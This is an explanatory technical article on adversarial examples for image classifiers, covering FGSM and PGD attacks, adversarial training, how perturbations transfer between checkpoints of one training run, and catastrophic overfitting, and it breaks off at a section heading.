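# Transfer of adversarial examples between checkpoints and training stages of a model

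## Adversarial training, checkpoints and what it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Changing each pixel in a well-chosen pattern, by an amount too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly, often with high confidence. The same altered photograph often fools other classifiers too, including ones the attacker has never had access to, and researchers call this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues reported it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where their adversarial examples still caused errors in networks trained on a separate set of data, though they were much less effective.

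Most of the research since then looks at pairs of different models, but attacks can also transfer between checkpoints of a single model. Training keeps changing a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), and a checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. An alteration that fools one checkpoint can fail to fool another from the same run, even though the two share their architecture, training data and starting weights. Whether it fools both depends mostly on the length and direction of one vector.

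### Perturbations, and training against them

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ its correct label, $w$ the weights and $L(w,x,y)$ the loss, which is higher when the model's answer is worse. Training adjusts $w$ to reduce the loss. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to $x$, chosen to cause a wrong output and kept within a size limit $\epsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets each coordinate of the input, such as a pixel value, change by up to $\epsilon$, while an $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of $\delta$ at $\epsilon$.

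The vector in question is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of the input goes up. (Training itself uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the weights.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a very cheap attack out of it, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. The attacker looks only at the sign of each coordinate of the gradient and takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

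$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w,x,y)\big)$$

They argue that such a crude move works because many tiny changes add up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while $\epsilon$ stays fixed. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

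A stronger attack takes many small steps. PGD-k (projected gradient descent with k steps) moves a distance $\alpha$ at a time and, whenever a step leaves the allowed region, goes back to the nearest point inside it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection back onto the allowed region. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point.

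Adversarial training uses such attacks as training material. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work took over, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$D$ is the data distribution and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner part is an attack that finds, for each example, the perturbation that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice researchers run a few steps of PGD and train on the perturbed examples. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with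 $\epsilon = 8$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

An exact solution to the formula would resist every allowed perturbation, including any that fooled an earlier version of the model. The procedure, however, trains the network only on perturbations that work against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues already described their own version as continually renewing the supply of adversarial examples to match the current model. We therefore have to measure whether the model at epoch 60 still resists the perturbations it was trained on at epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the whole training set).

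### Source, target and several ways of counting

Measuring transfer requires a source checkpoint, on which the attacker computes the perturbation, and a target checkpoint, on which the attacker then tries it. When the target belongs to somebody else and the attacker can't inspect it, the source is called a surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of perturbations that fool the source and also fool the target.

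Papers measure transfer in different ways, and the differences are large enough to change a conclusion. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, report an attack success rate, which is the share of *all* the perturbed images that the target misclassifies, whether or not they fooled the source. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 images with $\epsilon = 16/255$ and tested them on other networks. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The transfer rate, which counts only the images that fooled the source, could therefore be anywhere between about 8% and 100%, depending on how far the two sets of fooled images overlap. A ten-step version of the same attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% and VGG-16 on 36.5%, so its transfer rate must be between 36% and 37%.

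*TRS* (2021), a theoretical study of transfer between the members of an ensemble, uses a stricter definition, in which a perturbation transfers only if both models classify the clean input correctly and misclassify the perturbed one. This condition matters for checkpoints because a model a few epochs into training misclassifies many clean images, and without the condition each of those mistakes would count as a successful attack.

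### What a borrowed perturbation does to the target's loss

Call the source A and the target B, and write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for their input gradients at the same clean input. The attacker has computed $\delta$ on A. If B's loss is close to a straight slope around $x$, then

$$L_B(x+\delta) \approx L_B(x) + \delta \cdot g_B$$

so B's loss rises by about $\delta \cdot g_B$. The source enters only through $\delta$. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what follows. Under an $\ell_2$ limit and the same straight-slope assumption, the best attack on A spends the whole budget along A's gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\, g_A / \|g_A\|$. Put that into the line above and B's loss rises by

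$$\epsilon \, \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|} = \epsilon \, \|g_B\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of A's gradient has dropped out and only its direction is left. An attacker who could work on B directly would get $\epsilon\|g_B\|$, the same expression with $\cos\theta = 1$. So the cosine, which goes by the name of gradient alignment, is simply the fraction of the damage that survives the trip from A to B.

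A transferred attack can now fail in two quite different ways. B's gradient may be short, in which case nothing within the size limit raises B's loss by much and B resists its own attack as well. Or the gradients may point apart. Then B's gradient can be as long as you like and B as fragile as you like, and A's perturbation will still miss, because B's weak spot lies in another direction. (With an $\ell_\infty$ limit the formula changes slightly: the rise is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_A)\cdot g_B$, out of a possible $\epsilon\|g_B\|_1$, where $\|g_B\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of B's gradient. The two ways of failing are the same.)

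Demontis and colleagues tested the account on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images to train each target and a separate 5,900 to train each surrogate. Within any one learning method, models with stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the learned function simple) had smaller input gradients and withstood attack better. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients lined up well with the target's. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports supporting evidence from larger networks. Across several architectures and nine attack methods, adversarial examples with a larger input gradient on the target tended to transfer more. However, the researchers measured the gradients at the adversarial examples, and the usual classification loss has larger gradients where a model is already wrong, so successful transfer may itself account for some of the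 correlation.

The earliest evidence that transfer depends on the target's sensitivity is a by-product of the FGSM experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on each other's adversarial examples. Examples made on the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. The target's sensitivity can account for this twofold difference, whereas alignment hardly can, because the angle between two vectors is the same from both sides.

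Alignment is a property of a pair of models rather than of a single model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) supports this view with experiments on software that detects faked images. Transfer depended strongly on what the source and target had in common, with shared architecture mattering more under one attack and shared pretraining and training data under another. Checkpoints from a single run share all of these, so attacks should transfer easily between them if this kind of similarity is all that matters. However, the study used only one training run per detector and so did not measure how much a model changes from its earlier checkpoints.

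### Two checkpoints, with numbers

A toy example shows how two such checkpoints can both be easy to fool without having any attacks in common. The input has four coordinates, $x = (1,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ -0.2)$. A checkpoint with weights $w$ computes the score $w \cdot x$, and its answer is correct if the score is positive. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon = 0.4$.

Checkpoint A has weights $(1, 2, 2, -2)$, which gives a score of $1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.2$. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.4 wherever the weight is positive and adds 0.4 wherever it is negative, so A's perturbation is $(-0.4, -0.4, -0.4, +0.4)$. This is the FGSM perturbation, and because the score is linear, no other allowed perturbation lowers it more. The score falls by 0.4 times the sum of the absolute weights, or $0.4 \times 7 = 2.8$, to −0.6, so A misclassifies the input.

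Checkpoint B comes from later in the same imaginary run. Its weights are $(1, 2, -2, 2)$, so the last two have changed sign. B's score on the clean input is $1 + 0.4 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.6$, which is correct by a small margin. Its own attack, $(-0.4, -0.4, +0.4, -0.4)$, also lowers the score by 2.8, to −2.2, so B is if anything easier to break than A.

A's perturbation changes B's score by $-0.4 - 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = +0.4$, from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes B more sure of the right answer. B's perturbation also raises A's score, from 2.2 to 2.6, so neither attack transfers. The cosine between the two weight vectors is $-3/13$, about −0.23, and its negative sign predicts the direction of the change.

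Most neighbouring checkpoints won't differ that much. A checkpoint A′ shortly after A might have weights $(1, 2, 2, -1.5)$. Its clean score is 2.1, and A's perturbation lowers it to −0.5, so this attack does transfer. Because all four weights have the same signs in A and A′, no perturbation of the same size lowers the score of A′ further.

Let another checkpoint, C, have weights $(1, 0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$. It relies mostly on the first coordinate, which has a value of 1, so a change of 0.4 cannot reverse its sign. It gives less weight to the other three, whose signs an attacker can easily reverse.

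| Checkpoint | Weights | Score on clean input | Score under A's perturbation | Score under its own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 2, −2) | 2.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| A′ | (1, 2, 2, −1.5) | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (1, 2, −2, 2) | 0.6 | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| C | (1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A's perturbation fails on both B and C. C is robust, so no perturbation within the limit can push its score below zero, whereas B withstands this one because it points in the wrong direction for B. Someone who saw only the column for A's perturbation would even prefer B, because B has the larger margin there.

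The example also shows why the length of the gradient alone is a poor measure of how easily a model is fooled. Doubling all of B's weights doubles both its gradient and its score, so exactly the same perturbations fool it as before. An attack's success depends on how far it can move the score compared with the score's distance from zero.

### When the loss surface bends

All the arithmetic above is exact because the scores are linear. Real networks have curvature, which is a third reason a transferred attack may not do what the gradients predict. The correction to the linear formula grows with the square of the perturbation's size, while the main term grows only in proportion to it, so the gradient at the clean input predicts the attack's effect less accurately as $\epsilon$ grows. Demontis and colleagues likewise note that the approximation holds for small perturbations, and for larger ones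 if the model has little curvature.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures the curvature of the loss surface by $\sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes from point to point, and $\sigma$ is the curvature in the direction where the surface bends most. The paper's lower bound on transfer includes curvature through the term $\sigma\epsilon^2/2$, the usual size of the error when a straight slope replaces a curved surface.

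Curvature can work in either direction. A well-aligned perturbation may fizzle out because the target's loss flattens a short way from $x$. A perturbation at right angles to the target's gradient, which should do nothing at all, may succeed because the loss turns upward further out. This second possibility is the main theoretical point of *TRS*. Two models can have gradients that are orthogonal almost everywhere while their decision boundaries (the surfaces where the answer changes) run arbitrarily close together, and then the same perturbation carries an input across both. Orthogonal gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth. For attacks that aim at one particular wrong label, *TRS* has the upper bound

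$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_A + \xi_B}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon G\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+\bar{S})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

in which $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two models' average losses on clean data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either of them has for the attacker's chosen label, $G$ is a cap on the length of the gradients, $\bar{S}$ is the highest cosine between them at any input, and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradients may change. Lower alignment brings the bound down and so does lower curvature. It holds only while the denominator is positive, which means for small $\epsilon$. And since $\bar{S}$ and $\beta$ are worst cases over every possible input, the formula is better as a guide to which quantities matter than as a way to calculate a transfer rate.

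Networks seem to be less linear along the directions attackers use than Goodfellow and colleagues supposed when they argued that near-linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts how often a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line through the input, and finds significantly more crossings along the FGSM direction than along a random one. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracks the cosine similarity between source and target gradients during an iterative attack, and finds that it tends to keep falling after the first few iterations. Alignment measured at the clean input can therefore overstate what is left by the end of a PGD run. This would also fit the figures from Wang and colleagues, where ten steps raised the success rate on the source from 49.2%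 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 from 54.6% to 36.5%, because the extra steps exploited features of the source's loss surface that VGG-16 doesn't have.

Adversarial training makes models smoother, so robust checkpoints should follow the first-order account better than ordinary ones do. But it also changes the direction of their gradients. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates against perturbations of increasing size and found that attacks transferred better as the perturbations grew, then worse. They attribute this to a trade-off in which larger perturbations keep making the surrogate smoother but also keep making its gradients less similar to those of a target trained on clean data.

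Published results partly disagree about which sources make the best attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which measures transfer by the target's remaining accuracy on ImageNet photographs at $\epsilon = 16$, found that adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy more than standard ones did for every kind of target. The 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10 found the same for robust targets but the opposite for ordinary ones. A naturally trained wide network had 79.7% accuracy on PGD examples from an adversarially trained network of the same design, but 0.0% on examples from another naturally trained one. The two studies used different sizes, attacks and architectures, which may explain the conflict, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a ranking of sources from one setting holds in another.

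### Why a low transfer rate doesn't make the target robust

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated $\epsilon$. The description of the attack has to include the model on which the attacker computed it, because the same network can score very differently depending on that model. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. It scored 86.0% against PGD-7 examples from a naturally trained copy, which alone would suggest that it was almost immune. It scored 64.2% against the same attack from an independently trained robust copy, and 50.0% against PGD-7 computed on its own weights. Using twenty steps instead of seven lowered the last figure to 45.8%.

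A second network in the same study is close to a real example of checkpoint B. It had the same wide architecture, but its training used only FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 0.0% against PGD examples computed on its own weights, but between 56.5% and 71.6% against PGD examples from naturally trained and PGD-trained networks. On their own, the transfer results might well suggest moderate robustness.

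Any comparison between checkpoints needs the target's accuracy under a strong attack on its own weights, reported next to the transfer figure at the same $\epsilon$. The FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% against FGSM on its own weights, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, and that result alone would have ranked it the most robust model in the study. The 2014 experiments show a milder sign of the same problem. The adversarially trained digit classifier had an error rate of 17.9% under its own FGSM attack and 19.6% under the one borrowed from the ordinary network. If the loss were linear in the input, no borrowed perturbation could raise the loss more than the model's own, so when a borrowed one does more harm, the model's own attack was too weak to find the worst case.

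The same caution applies to the few reported results on transfer within a single training run. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found high transfer between neighbouring epochs. They also remark that perturbations from early epochs tend to be useless later, which they attribute to drastic weight changes early in training. But large weight changes could turn A into either B or C. The old perturbations would stop working in both cases, and only an attack on the later checkpoint itself would show which had happened.

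## Attacks carried from one epoch to the next during adversarial training

Zheng and colleagues made the most direct measurement of transfer between neighbouring checkpoints. They trained a classifier T with PGD-10 and kept copies of it from the three preceding epochs, T1, T2 and T3, with T3 the most recent. They trained three more models, S1, S2 and S3, in the same way but from different random seeds. They then attacked each of these six models with PGD-20 and tested the resulting examples on T, using both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

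The paper measures transfer in two ways. Error-rate transferability is the ratio between the numbers of adversarial examples that the source and target models misclassify, and loss transferability is the ratio between their losses. The paper's definitions put the source on top of both fractions, which can't be right, because worse transfer would then give a higher score and the paper treats higher scores as better transfer. For example, if the source misclassifies 500 of its own adversarial examples, a target that misclassifies 470 of them would score 500/470, or 1.06, and a target that misclassifies only 250 would score 2. The fractions must be target over source, which gives 0.94 and 0.5.

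All three neighbouring checkpoints scored above 0.93 on both measures and beat the models from other seeds. This is a demanding comparison because Mądry and colleagues considered networks with the same architecture and training method but different starting weights to be the likely worst case for a defender facing transfer attacks. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, examples from an independent robust copy caused only about 0.72 times as many errors as an attack on the target itself.

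The error-rate score compares two totals that may include different images, and both totals count images that the models misclassify without any attack. A score of 0.93 therefore doesn't quite mean that 93% of the attacks survived. Zheng and colleagues report a PGD-10 model for CIFAR-10 that misclassified 12.5% of clean images and 52.9% of images under PGD-20. Between two such models, a perturbation that did nothing would still score about 0.24. Subtracting the clean errors from both totals would lower a score of 0.93 to about 0.91, so the finding still holds.

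### Building up an attack over many epochs

If a perturbation from the previous epoch still works, an attacker can start from it instead of from the clean image. Zheng and colleagues tested this with what they call an accumulative attack. To attack the model at epoch $n$, they go back $m-1$ epochs to the checkpoint $f_{n-m+1}$ and run $k$ steps of PGD on it from the clean image. They then load the next epoch's checkpoint and run $k$ more steps, starting from the perturbation they already have. They repeat this for each checkpoint through $f_n$, then measure the loss on $f_n$. With $m=1$, this is ordinary PGD-k.

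Longer chains produced higher losses for the same $k$. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs reached the same loss as 35 ordinary steps on the final model. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over 10 epochs matched 12 ordinary steps. Steps on older checkpoints were therefore about as effective as steps on the final one.

The attack revises the perturbation at every epoch, and the revisions can be large, so the experiment doesn't show that a perturbation from ten epochs ago still fools the current model. When Zheng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with one attack step per epoch, they used steps of 0.015 and a size limit of 0.031 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). At that step size, a pixel's perturbation can go from the lower limit, −0.031, to the upper one in five steps. If the accumulative attack used similar steps, the perturbation at the tenth epoch may keep nothing from the first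 few.

On MNIST, the steps were only 0.01 and the limit was 0.3, so the last ten steps can move a pixel by at most a third of the limit. An attack as strong as PGD-35 therefore probably still relies on steps from more than ten epochs earlier. This is the paper's best hint that attacks carry over across many epochs. But MNIST is also where one would most expect this, because a network that learns most of its task quickly may not change much afterwards. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, saved their MNIST models every five updates instead of every epoch because the networks already performed well within a single epoch.

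### Training on recycled perturbations

Zheng and colleagues turned the accumulative attack into a training method, ATTA (adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples). ATTA-k stores a perturbed copy of every training image. In each epoch, it runs $k$ attack steps on the current model starting from the stored copy, updates the weights on the result and stores that result for the next epoch. It limits the total perturbation from the original image to $\epsilon$, however many epochs the perturbation accumulates over.

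Data augmentation makes it harder to reuse perturbations across epochs. CIFAR-10 training usually flips each image at random and shifts it by up to four pixels, differently at every epoch. If the image moves but its perturbation doesn't, the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels it was computed for. ATTA therefore records the random transformation, reverses it after the attack and stores the perturbation in the coordinates of the original image. It keeps a padded version of the image so that perturbations near the edge aren't lost.

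ATTA's robustness depends heavily on reversing the augmentation between epochs. With one attack step per epoch, ATTA reached 51.0% accuracy against PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. When Zheng and colleagues kept the augmentation but stopped reversing it, robust accuracy fell to 42.6% and clean accuracy rose from 85.7% to 91.7%. Ordinary training with PGD-3 gave similar results (41.4% and 90.0%), which suggests that the misplaced perturbations had become weak attacks. Removing augmentation altogether also lowered robust accuracy, to 41.6%.

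ATTA also periodically replaces the perturbations with small random ones, to clear out useless ones from the early epochs. Zheng and colleagues did this every ten epochs in their 40-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, but never in their 60-epoch MNIST runs.

The results for CIFAR-10 compare ordinary adversarial training with ATTA at one and ten attack steps:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Training time (minutes) |
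|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 21.6% | 435 |
| PGD-10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 46.8% | 2,027 |
| ATTA-1 | 85.7% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 134 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.8% | 54.3% | 52.6% | 690 |

A single attack step per epoch gives 22.3% when it starts afresh each time and 51.0% when it starts from the previous epoch's perturbation. On MNIST, ATTA-1 reached 96.3% accuracy against PGD-40 after 297 seconds of training, while ordinary PGD-40 training took 3,933 seconds to reach 96.2%.

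The paper's introduction reports speed-ups of 12.2 times for MNIST and 14.1 times for CIFAR-10, but the training times differ by factors of 13.2 and 15.1. The introduction's figures are evidently these ratios minus one. Reusing perturbations explains only part of the gain. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per epoch as PGD-10 and still finished 2.9 times faster. This factor must come from differences in code and settings, since the researchers ran the baselines with their original authors' code and recommended settings. Going from ten steps to one saves the remaining factor of 5.1.

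The gain in robustness has the same weakness, since a different training schedule can change robust accuracy by itself. ATTA-1's lead over PGD-10 training also shrinks under a stronger attack, from 3.9 points under PGD-20 to 1.4 under PGD-100. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, ATTA-1 was 2.7 points behind PGD-10 under PGD-100. Reuse clearly reduces the computation needed for training, but the evidence that it makes models more robust is weaker.

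### Longer gaps

Zheng and colleagues tested unchanged perturbations across at most three epochs. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, covered almost a whole training run but tested only one target model. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, then used test images to generate adversarial examples against its earlier checkpoints and tried these on the final model.

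The final model responded to adversarial examples from the early epochs much as it did to clean images. Later checkpoints produced stronger examples, and their strength rose sharply at the first drop in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, that drop came after epoch 100, and the weights changed little from then on. A second architecture, ResNet-50, showed the same pattern.

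The number of epochs between two checkpoints is a poor measure of how much they differ. Against the final model, attacks made on checkpoints from just before and just after the learning rate drop seem to differ more than attacks from the start and end of the long stretch that follows. We can also conclude less from the score of 0.93, because Zheng and colleagues measured it at only one point in each run, and three epochs at a low learning rate may change a network less than one epoch near the start.

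The old perturbations may fail because the final model is robust, or because its weak spots lie in other directions, as with checkpoint B in the toy example of the previous section. Gupta and colleagues' comparison helps separate these explanations because they also attacked the final model directly at the same $\epsilon$. The direct attack still fooled the model on images where the early perturbations did almost nothing. The model was not robust on those images, so the early perturbations must have pointed in the wrong direction. On the images that resisted both attacks, robustness may be the whole explanation.

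Gupta and colleagues therefore skipped the early attacks. They trained on clean images at first and switched to PGD examples before the learning rate dropped. The resulting models were about as accurate as fully adversarially trained ones, or better, on both clean and attacked images, and training took as little as 40% of the time. Switching after the drop made both accuracies worse. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly reports that using the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved final robustness. Both results fit the idea that early perturbations have little to do with the final model's weaknesses, although the experiments tested which attacks are necessary during training, not whether attacks transfer.

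Training with single-step attacks can reverse the pattern, making early checkpoints the stronger sources of adversarial examples. In 2018, Vivek and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples, saved them after every epoch, and tested the best model of each run on FGSM examples from all the saved checkpoints. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the most damaging early checkpoint reduced accuracy to 56.1% on CIFAR-10 and 44.0% on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues later wrote that nobody had studied transfer between epochs of the same training run, which was not quite right given this earlier work.

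Vivek and colleagues attribute this to single-step training, which they say teaches a network to generate weak attacks instead of resisting strong ones. If so, the late checkpoints fail as sources because FGSM no longer works properly on them. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) found that half-trained sources had no advantage in transfer between two networks that did withstand multi-step attacks, so Vivek and colleagues' ordering probably doesn't hold for robust models in general.

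### How fast the directions drift

The direction of a perturbation is a finer measure of transfer than whether the attack succeeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) computed a single-step perturbation for each of 1,000 film reviews at every epoch of a language classifier's adversarial training. From one epoch to the next, the perturbations kept the same sign in 77% to 97% of their dimensions, where two unrelated perturbations would match in about half.

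These figures can be converted into the cosine from the previous section. If every coordinate of a perturbation has the same size and a share $p$ of the signs agree, the cosine between the two perturbations is $2p-1$. So 77% agreement corresponds to a cosine of 0.54, and 97% to 0.94.

The study measured agreement only between successive epochs, which leaves open how much of an attack's direction survives over many epochs. For a rough calculation, suppose each sign flips independently and has the same probability $p$ of staying unchanged at every epoch. After $t$ epochs, the expected cosine with the original direction is $(2p-1)^t$. With 97% agreement per epoch, the cosine after ten epochs is still 0.54. With 77% agreement, it is 0.002, too small for the original direction to be useful. The real decay is probably slower, because the coordinates most likely to flip are those with gradients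 near zero, and they can flip back.

There is some evidence about how attacks on a finished model affect its earlier checkpoints, though it comes from ordinary training. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, made FGSM examples for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded their loss on 100 checkpoints from its training. The losses of clean and adversarial images followed different courses, and the researchers used this difference to build a detector. It takes the finished model's answer as the label, right or wrong, and computes how strongly each past checkpoint disagrees with it. The detector was more than 97% accurate while rejecting 1% of clean inputs. It could not have worked if the past checkpoints had all been fooled into the same answer with the same confidence they show on clean images. However, we can't read a transfer rate from the raw curves, because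 they overlap heavily and show only losses.

It is still unclear whether attacks on a late robust checkpoint fool the early ones, or how quickly transfer decays in the middle of a run. A full matrix, with every checkpoint of one adversarial training run as both source and target, would settle both questions, but nobody seems to have published one. Gupta and colleagues' results fill in only the column for the final model. Miller and Vosoughi came closest in form, with a grid of every third epoch, but their sources and targets came from two separate runs of ordinary training. Newer work such as *Defense That Attacks* compares finished models.

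### Later uses of old perturbations and old weights

Most methods that followed ATTA use old perturbations as a starting point for single-step training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) compares three starting points: the perturbations from the previous batch, the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and a running combination of that image's gradients over all previous epochs. Only the last two rely on an attack carrying over between epochs for the same image, because the previous batch contains different images. A follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), explicitly justifies the approach by transferability and notes that storing the perturbations takes memory but no extra gradient computations.

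Storing a perturbation for every training image can take substantial memory. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so at four bytes per value the perturbations take about 0.6 gigabytes. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, and would need about 720 gigabytes. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) raises this objection to both ATTA and its single-step successors. It returns to random starting points, which it found to give comparable robustness with fewer training resources. The 2024 work on text combines the two approaches, taking the direction of the starting perturbation from the previous epoch and setting its size in each dimension at random.

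Adversarial training can also use attacks made on earlier checkpoints. Vivek and colleagues saved a copy of the network whenever its training loss had dropped by another 0.2, and made some of the training examples by attacking these copies in turn. With this method, the worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 across FGSM attacks from different checkpoints rose from 56.1% to 79.3% at $\epsilon = 8/255$. However, a network can do well against all of these attacks and still misclassify examples from a multi-step attack.

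Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learn from the Past*, use old weights for the defence instead. Their framework, LAST, assumes that an attacker working on the current weights has no information about earlier ones, so an earlier state of the model should suffer less from the attack. They illustrate this with the input gradients of a model and one of its earlier states for a photograph of a horse. In the algorithm, though, the earlier state is only one weight update old. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks carried over almost intact after whole epochs, each containing many updates, so it is hard to see how weights from a single update ago could be usefully hidden from the attacker.

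The update rule suggests another explanation. LAST computes the perturbation $\delta$ on the current weights $w_i$, takes a training step of size $\beta$ from the *previous* weights $w_{i-1}$, and then moves the current weights a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the result:

$$\tilde{w} = w_{i-1} - \beta \nabla_w L(w_{i-1}, x+\delta, y), \qquad w_{i+1} = w_i - \gamma\,(w_i - \tilde{w})$$

Substituting the left-hand equation into the right-hand one gives

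$$w_{i+1} - w_i = -\gamma\,(w_i - w_{i-1}) - \gamma\beta \nabla_w L(w_{i-1}, x+\delta, y)$$

Liu and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.8$, so each update reverses four fifths of the previous one and then adds a new step. They compare their rule to momentum, but momentum repeats part of the previous update instead of reversing it. If the gradient stayed constant, the steps would settle at $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, or 0.44, times their ordinary size. Smaller, less erratic steps might well be enough to explain the smoother training curves the paper reports.

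Liu and colleagues report improvements over PGD training of up to 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 20.3% on CIFAR-100, but these are relative figures for attacks twice the size used in training, and the absolute gains are modest. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, accuracy at $\epsilon = 16/255$ rose from 13.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.7% to 8.0% on CIFAR-100. At the training size of $8/255$, it rose from 47.1% to 47.7% on CIFAR-10, a difference about as large as the variation between random seeds, and from 21.1% to 23.1% on CIFAR-100.

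## Sudden loss of robustness in single-step adversarial training

In Zheng and colleagues' PGD training, attacks carried over almost intact from one epoch to the next. But a network trained on single-step attacks such as FGSM can go from fairly robust to not robust at all within one epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. It is probably the most extreme case of nearby checkpoints behaving differently under attack.

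### The collapse, epoch by epoch and batch by batch

Wong and colleagues wanted to train robust networks with little compute, so they trained one on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points. The finished network classified 85.2% of clean images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Its learning curves show that it was reasonably robust until PGD accuracy fell to zero within a couple of epochs, while FGSM accuracy rose to its highest level yet. When they stopped training just before the fall, accuracy was 38.9% under PGD but only 71.1% on clean images.

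Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the same event in a similar network. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did. Then, around epoch 23, PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing only with FGSM would have made the network look twice as robust.

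Checkpoints saved once per epoch are too far apart to show how robustness is lost. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall, the cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations had already declined from 0.79 to 0.32. About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images that the network had classified by a small margin.

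A multi-step attack can also miss the collapse if it is too weak. Pan's collapsed network scored 86% against PGD-3 with steps of 2/255. Three such steps cover only 6/255, which is less than the size limit allows.

### Why one step stops working

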